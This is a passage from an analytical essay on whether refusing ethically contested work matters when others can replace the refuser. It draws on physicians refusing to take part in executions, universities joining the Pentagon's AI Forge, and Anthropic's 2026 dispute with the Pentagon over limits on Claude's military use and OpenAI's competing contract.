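In February 2006 a federal judge, Jeremy Fogel, was considering whether California's three-drug injection might leave a prisoner, Michael Morales, conscious and in pain. He told the state either to change the drugs or to have medical experts verify that Morales was unconscious. The state chose to use experts. Denno (2007) reports in *The Lethal Injection Quandary* that prison officials found two willing anaesthesiologists in one day and promised them anonymity.

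The doctors had expected only to observe. Sullivan (2006) reported on American public radio that they withdrew at about two in the morning, when it became clear the state needed them to monitor Morales' consciousness. Officials then looked for a doctor, nurse or other licensed professional to inject a fatal dose of barbiturate. They found nobody and called off the execution, according to the Associated Press' *California delays execution* (2006).

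The doctors' refusal stopped one execution, and California has not scheduled another since, mostly because of judges and politicians. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Twenty Years Since the Last Scheduled Execution in California* reports that Judge Fogel ruled in December 2006 that the state's procedure could lead to unconstitutional executions, and that Governor Gavin Newsom declared a moratorium in 2019.

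In Missouri, another federal judge, Fernando Gaitan, ordered the state to use a board-certified anaesthesiologist in executions. The state wrote to 298 of them in Missouri and southern Illinois, and the Los Angeles Times (2006) reported that none was willing. The Southeast Missourian's *Mo. details execution procedures, including use of medical staff* noted that the president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists had advised members to "steer clear".

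The refusal was complete, but the state found a way around it. In September Gaitan dropped the requirement, though he still wanted a better procedure, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Judge says Missouri must revise execution plan again* (2006). An appeals court upheld Missouri's procedure the following June. The state also passed a law that hid the identities of execution team members, let them sue anyone who named them and barred licensing boards from disciplining them. By 2014 the team included a board-certified anaesthesiologist identified in court papers only as "M3", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctors assist in executions despite ethics rules* (2014).

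A dissent in *Zink v. Lombardi*, a 2014 case in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, lists eight men Missouri executed between November 2013 and July 2014. One was Michael Taylor, whose lawsuit had led to Gaitan's order.

Missouri may not have looked very hard. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Law Reviews Physician Participation in Lethal Injection Executions* summarises law professor Ty Alper's argument that many doctors regularly take part and that states exaggerate how hard they are to find. A state that wanted the judge to drop his requirement had little reason to find someone who could meet it. Lethal injection had also long continued despite the medical profession's disapproval. Vu (2007), in *Death Penalty on Hold*, counted 897 such executions over 25 years, but reported that the conflict between medical ethics and court orders had halted executions in North Carolina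 as well.

Doctors also disagree about how much worse an execution is without them. Bonchek (2007), in *Lethal Injection*, blamed their absence for outdated drugs and inconsistently qualified technicians, although he did not favour the death penalty. If he is right, prisoners suffered because doctors kept their hands clean, as Glover feared. *The absence of cruelty is not the presence of humanness* counters that non-doctors can insert the needle, prepare the drugs and comfort the prisoner. On that view, *d* is small, and the appeal to humaneness mainly serves to draw doctors into executions.

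M3 also shows that some kinds of reputation are easy to replace. Nobody outside the prison system knew who M3 was, but Missouri could still tell a court that a certified specialist was present, and any other certified specialist would have served the same purpose. When an audience wants only a qualification, *q* is close to 1. An AI safety researcher whose name legislators recognise is much harder to replace.

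### Who is willing now

Many universities are willing to do AI safety research for the Pentagon. AI Forge, the forum that DARPA and the National Science Foundation set up, listed 129 participating institutions on its website in August 2026. It covers subjects central to AI safety: interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control (ensuring that the model performs reliably) and robustness against attack. Its government sponsors include the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and the special operations command.

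The list includes Cornell and the University of Illinois, where physicists began the Star Wars boycott, and MIT, whose president had refused to let officials use the university. This doesn't mean opinion on those campuses has reversed, since Cornell and MIT had already allowed their professors to take Star Wars money.

The rules make any one university easy to replace. Each university may submit only one proposal per round, a council chooses some for a "Pitch Day", and the winners get 12-month awards, with budgets capped at $1.5 million in the first round. If a university declines to compete, the next-best proposal moves up, so *r* is very close to 1 for an award that many teams want.

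They also ask universities for something close to the institutional endorsement that Paul Gray accused the Star Wars recruiters of seeking. Every AI Forge proposal must include a letter of endorsement signed by the university's administration. The letter endorses the proposal, not the Pentagon's weapons, but an official could still use the 129 names and the signed letters to suggest that American universities stood behind military AI.

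The list shows little about how many names could lend the work legitimacy. Institutions join for many reasons, no projects were active in August, and a legislator probably already expects universities to seek federal money. The reply is therefore strongest here. A little-known interpretability researcher who stays out of AI Forge changes almost nothing about the work and withholds a name that few people would have noticed. A scientist whom the public knows for warning about AI would be withholding a name that is harder to replace.

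### Refusing alone and refusing together

Glover's story of the bandits is a reason not to dismiss one name among 129 as adding nothing. In the story, 100 bandits each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. Feeling guilty, they return the next week and each take a single bean from every plate. No bandit now takes enough from anyone for that person to notice, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that when many tiny contributions add up to a real harm, each person is responsible for a share of it. If AI Forge makes military AI noticeably more respectable, each institution is responsible for about 1/129 of that, assuming they contribute equally. The share is small, so a modest gain in safety could outweigh it.

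A boycott can win over nearly a whole profession and still fail, because an employer needs only enough people to fill its jobs. If each of Missouri's 298 anaesthesiologists had had a 1% chance of agreeing to take the job, independently of the others, the state would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one.

But an organised refusal, unlike a lone one, can lower the chance of replacement, and by keeping the best-known people away it can also lower the legitimacy that a replacement would lend. In the model, if a pledge cut *r* from 0.9 to 0.6, joining would go from a benefit of 0.46 to a harm of 2.36, even if *q* stayed at 0.8. Each refusal then gives the next researcher a stronger reason to refuse, an example of what Glover called a spiral. He warned that nobody can tell in advance where a spiral will start.

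The danger is that a pledge could attract everyone who cares about safety and nobody else, leaving only reckless people to hire. The safety gained over the replacement could then rise from 2 to nearly 6, the level at which joining would break even in that example.

In the cases here, organised refusal worked best where the institution needed something only the refusers could give. A court had required California to use a licensed professional, and KAIST wanted to collaborate with the people boycotting it. Refusal worked badly where officials could change the requirement, keep the recruit's identity secret or turn to a rival group, as the Pentagon did when it preferred psychologists to psychiatrists for interrogations. The rival can also be a company, as when OpenAI agreed a contract with the Pentagon in 2026 after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms.

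AI safety researchers have neither advantage in most military work. No court has ordered the Pentagon to get their approval before it fields a weapon, and many of the skills the Pentagon needs are common in industry. Researchers would find it easier to sustain a pledge not to lend their names to a programme's publicity or advisory boards than a pledge not to do the work, because their endorsement is the hardest thing to replace.

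### Do participants change military conduct?

The reply holds only if the careful researcher would probably be replaced and would also make the programme safer than the replacement would. There is little evidence that this second condition is met. The medical staff at CIA interrogations may have spared some detainees harm, but Michael Wessells could not get the psychologists' task force to set clear limits.

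The biologist Matthew Meselson is a more encouraging example. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls that he got into the subject in the summer of 1963 through a friend who advised the new US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Meselson worked for the agency and later argued against biological weapons to Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser. Nixon renounced the weapons in November 1969 and toxins a few months later. He had other reasons, including doubts about their usefulness, so the decision can't be credited to Meselson alone.

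But Meselson's agency existed to control weapons, and he did not have to help make any. He could learn what the government knew while arguing that it should stop making them. His success supports engaging with government, but it is weaker evidence for taking a job like George's.

Scientists closer to the weapons have a more mixed record. In a dissertation on the same American programme, Vogel describes prominent microbiologists who organised the research during the Second World War and went on advising the military in the Cold War. They had informal influence inside the classified world, but they also disciplined dissent among fellow microbiologists, so their access came with the loss of some outside criticism that might have changed the programme sooner.

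Vogel also traces the laboratory safety technology that developed alongside the weapons. Better safety equipment protects people who handle dangerous germs, whatever their purpose. It presumably also made the weapons research easier to continue, and that research lasted until a president ended it.

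## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2024 to 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, a company known for AI safety research, over how the military could use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The dispute tests both the legitimization argument and the reply that refusing only leaves the work to others. But it concerns a company, so it bears only indirectly on individual researchers, who rarely have a product that a military would miss if they withdrew it.

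### From contractor to "supply chain risk"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, partly through Anthropic's partnership with the software company Palantir. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists the facts that neither side disputed, and much of what the public knows about the later negotiations comes from it.

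Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave other customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what officials asked Claude to do. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

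On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, signed a new AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, and he may have meant agreement among officials as much as the behaviour of AI systems. He wanted the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and he counted testing and certification rules that slowed things down among the "blockers" to remove. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract within 180 days.

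Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions.

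Amodei answered on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. That night Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own agreement to put AI models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026).

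Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on the other law, upheld the designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the majority saw "ample support" for the designation.

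On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to the rehearing because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

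### Did Anthropic's reputation make military AI more acceptable?

If Anthropic's reputation was useful to the Pentagon, officials should have mentioned it when people questioned their use of AI. In the exchanges that the California court described, they praised how well Claude worked. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reports the Pentagon's position that laws and internal policies already restricted mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, added that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing", asking people to trust the armed forces rather than their supplier.

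Hegseth attacked Anthropic's reputation directly, accusing the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and of cloaking itself in the rhetoric of effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it has many supporters in AI safety.

Officials had little reason to praise Anthropic's ethics during a quarrel, so their speeches and budget requests from 2024 and 2025 would be a better test. An opinion poll could also help, but only if pollsters asked people whether Anthropic's involvement made them trust the Pentagon's AI more, rather than which side they supported.

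Journalists who brought up Anthropic's reputation often asked whether it could survive military work. Scientific American questioned whether "safety first" AI was compatible with a client that wanted systems able to act on their own at military scale. The AI Now Institute promoted a podcast whose host contrasted Anthropic's standing as one of the most safety-oriented AI companies with its Palantir and Pentagon deals. A supplier known for caution may therefore attract more scrutiny than credit, at least from reporters who follow the subject closely.

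The best support for the legitimization argument comes from OpenAI. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) defended the company's deal by claiming that it had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, "including Anthropic's". The comparison is most reassuring to readers who think Anthropic's standards were high. OpenAI therefore used its rival's reputation to make its own military work look safe, the day after Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon for refusing its terms. Applicants used the law professor's reputation in a similar way when they listed her as their ethics adviser after she had turned them down.

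OpenAI also promised to have "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". It cited its staff's involvement as "additional assurance" that the Pentagon could not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Justice Department lawyers had similarly relied on medical staff, but those staff could stop an interrogation. OpenAI did not say whether its researchers could stop a use they thought unsafe. Because the work is classified, they may also be unable to tell the public if something goes wrong.

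OpenAI's announcement is direct evidence that a company has presented safety researchers as a reason to trust military AI. It doesn't show that anyone was persuaded, and Amodei was not. In a message to his staff that leaked in early March, he called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", which amounts to an accusation of safety-washing. He led a competitor and wrote the message within hours of losing the Pentagon's business. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he apologised for the message's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

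### The weapons Anthropic did not rule out

In his refusal, Amodei also argued for autonomous weapons. He called partially autonomous ones, like those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy", and wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that today's AI is too unreliable to power them and that the necessary oversight does not exist yet.

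Critics can fairly cite this as an example of normalization. Amodei was prepared to lose a large contract over fully autonomous weapons, but the disagreement was about whether the weapons were ready, not whether anyone should ever build them. An official who opposes a treaty on these weapons could now say that even Anthropic thinks the United States may need them, which would be more persuasive than the same claim from an arms manufacturer.

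His objection to mass domestic surveillance went further. He called such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", an objection that would apply however well the technology worked. He did not extend this objection to surveillance of foreigners, and he supported lawful foreign intelligence.

In Amodei's defence, he may sincerely believe that democracies will need autonomous weapons if their enemies have them, and stating an honest belief is not ethics-washing. He also drew attention to reliability just when Hegseth was trying to speed up deployment. Many people probably heard only that an AI company had refused to help build killer robots, and that impression would do the prohibition campaign more good than harm.

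Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who criticised AI companies for diluting the language of safety engineering, objects to what Anthropic was willing to sell. According to a journalist on Science Friday, Khlaaf pointed out that Amodei had accepted the use of Claude for decision support, including analysing data to identify bomb targets. The Pentagon was therefore using Claude in the war against Iran in a way that he had said was fine. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon’s Claude Use in Iran Is a Reminder* made the similar point that the company had objected to hypothetical future uses, not to anything the military was doing at the time.

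The scale of the bombing strengthens this criticism. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* reported that the military had used targeting tools that employ Claude. Striking over 1,000 targets in 24 hours means more than 40 an hour, so it matters a good deal how carefully people checked each one. Planners may have chosen and checked many of them before the war began.

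AI Now Institute's *Iran and AI on the Battlefield* introduces an interview with Khlaaf by noting that the attacks on Iran hit a girls' elementary school, killing at least 165 people. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Anthropic AI reportedly used in US-Israel strikes on Iran* cited reports that the military had used Claude for intelligence, target selection and simulations, but Claude's exact role remained undisclosed. The reports don't show whether Claude was involved in the school strike.

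Some critics go further and argue that companies with a reputation for safety opened the way for others to sell AI to armed forces. The timing gives this argument some support. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and OpenAI said it had waited to do classified work until its safeguards were ready.

OpenAI removed a ban on military uses from its terms in 2024, then made a deal with the weapons manufacturer Anduril and signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in June 2025, a month before Anthropic signed its own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had worked with the government for much longer. Anthropic led other AI companies into military work only if its example drew in a company that would otherwise have stayed out, or made customers and employees more tolerant of those that joined. The order of events can't show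 whether either happened.

### What Anthropic achieved from the inside

Anthropic kept two restrictions in its military terms for about two years, which defenders of engagement can cite as something a company that refused all military work could not have done. But Amodei wrote that, as far as he knew, neither restriction had held back the military's use of Claude, and Anthropic would probably not have found out if officials had broken them. When the Pentagon asked for more freedom, the company gave up most of its other restrictions and was then expelled for keeping these two.

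The court record describes a more discouraging episode, in which an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned another contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop it. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael still treated the question as evidence of a "hostile posture". A careful participant can't make a programme much safer if officials regard questions as disloyal.

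Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon, which already used the company's AI, make autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. This counts against AE Studio's argument that a military has to care about alignment because it can't field unpredictable systems.

Only Anthropic's account of the offer is public, and the Pentagon may have refused for an ordinary reason, such as preferring another partner. Other parts of the Pentagon did want safety research. DARPA was looking for alignment researchers for its AICRAFT project in March, the same month Anthropic received its designation letter. A researcher's chance of improving military AI may therefore depend heavily on which office funds the work.

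Supporters of a ban have little reason to regret that the joint research never happened, because its success would have removed Anthropic's main objection to fully autonomous weapons.

### What the Pentagon got from OpenAI

The reply's prediction about replacement came true within hours. Hegseth was right that he had other suppliers. Scientific American reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to loosen safeguards for use on the Pentagon's unclassified systems. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* described plans to put xAI's Grok on classified networks as well.

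Replacing Claude itself was harder. The military reportedly used it in Iran within hours of Trump's order to stop. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth had formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April the company briefed officials on a newer model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had begun using it, according to news reports. The government kept returning for Claude's abilities rather than Anthropic's reputation, and few individual researchers have the bargaining power those abilities gave the company.

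OpenAI's terms differed from Anthropic's in what they prohibited and in how the company could enforce them.

| | Anthropic's military terms | OpenAI's agreement, as amended on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | A usage policy with specific restrictions | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The AI may not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
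| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Means of enforcement | Contract only | Contract, the company's own safety software, cloud-only access and cleared staff |

OpenAI's wording on weapons is weaker. The quoted clause forbids OpenAI's models from directing a weapon only if Pentagon policy requires human control over that weapon. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when they signed, even if these later change. That promise already matters, because in June Trump ordered an update of the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites.

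OpenAI's means of enforcement look stronger. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, whereas OpenAI says it can run software that checks for forbidden uses. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need an AI model on board, which its cloud-only agreement does not allow. This argument is open to doubt. Shoker, in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, calls the trigger the "least AIish component" of an AI weapon, and a model in a distant data centre might select the target and leave a much simpler machine to fire.

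OpenAI's changes to its surveillance terms are the best sign that Anthropic's refusal achieved something. Amodei had complained that the government could legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. OpenAI's original contract barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Four days after Amodei's statement, OpenAI announced new wording that ruled out deliberate surveillance with purchased data. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

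OpenAI did not credit Anthropic for the change, and criticism from its own users or staff may have mattered more. But Anthropic had made the subject impossible to avoid. A company that refuses work can therefore still influence the terms on which a rival takes it.

OpenAI also differs from the reckless replacement that defenders of engagement usually imagine, because it has its own safety researchers and listed three red lines to Anthropic's two. In the earlier model of replacement, refusing therefore loses less safety, but OpenAI lends much of the same legitimacy that Anthropic would have.

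Amy Zegart, a foreign policy scholar at the Hoover Institution, thought that an unelected company should not dictate the terms of national defence. The economist David Henderson (2026), in *Should People Be Free To Deal With the Department of War?*, replied that Anthropic was only stating its own limits, and that the Pentagon was free to find another supplier and had done so. His defence works well, because a company that the Pentagon can easily replace does not threaten democratic control. But such a company also has little control over weapons, so its refusal does less to restrain the military.

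### When officials do not want ethical cover

The legitimization argument usually assumes that a military wants to look responsible. The Star Wars officials wanted academic prestige, and the Pentagon's psychologists wanted their association's approval. Hegseth dismissed this sort of approval as utopian idealism.

A cautious supplier's reputation may even be a liability for an official like Michael. In his memo, he complained that Anthropic had used the negotiations for its own public relations and had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. If a company whose reputation gives the military credibility later withdraws its support in public, the military looks worse than if it had hired an unknown company. An official who tells people to trust the military and the law doesn't depend on the supplier's reputation and so avoids that risk.

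This weakens the critics' argument as it applies to the Pentagon's current leaders, who don't want the appearance of caution that respected researchers could give them. But it also weakens the reply that researchers can make systems safer by joining. Leaders who don't care about looking cautious may also have little patience with cautious advice, and researchers would then achieve less.

AI companies still need to reassure customers and employees they could lose over military work, and OpenAI's long public explanation of its contract seems better suited to them than to Hegseth. Some employees were clearly uneasy. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that OpenAI and Google staff filed in a personal capacity. Former heads of the armed services filed another, so people with military experience did not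 all share Hegseth's view.

The Pentagon also needs to recruit, and in his strategy Hegseth ordered the use of special hiring and pay powers to attract technical staff. An engineer put off by his language might feel better about working for DARPA after seeing well-known alignment researchers there. If so, the legitimacy that researchers lend is still valuable to the offices and companies that work under the defense secretary, even though he no longer values it, and later leaders may want it again.

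Government lawyers and judges also made use of warnings that safety researchers have given for years. Michael wrote in his memo that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data and might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

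Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) argued that Anthropic had helped supply the government's reasoning. The company had long said that advanced AI was too powerful to spread without controls, and officials could reply that such a powerful technology should not be left to a private company. But these warnings do not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. According to the California court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and the Pentagon was buying several of those. The government's remaining complaint was that it did not trust Anthropic.

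The dispute may also have increased the legitimacy Anthropic could lend in future. Until 2026 an outsider could have taken Anthropic for a willing supplier with a few conditions. It has since shown that it will refuse even when it fears losing billions of dollars in revenue. People have good reason to take a selective partner's approval more seriously. If Anthropic and the Pentagon settle, the agreement could make military AI look more trustworthy than their original contract did. The Pentagon would deserve that extra trust only if the settlement included limits somebody could check. Such a settlement is possible, since Amodei wrote in March that the company had "much more in common" with the department than differences.
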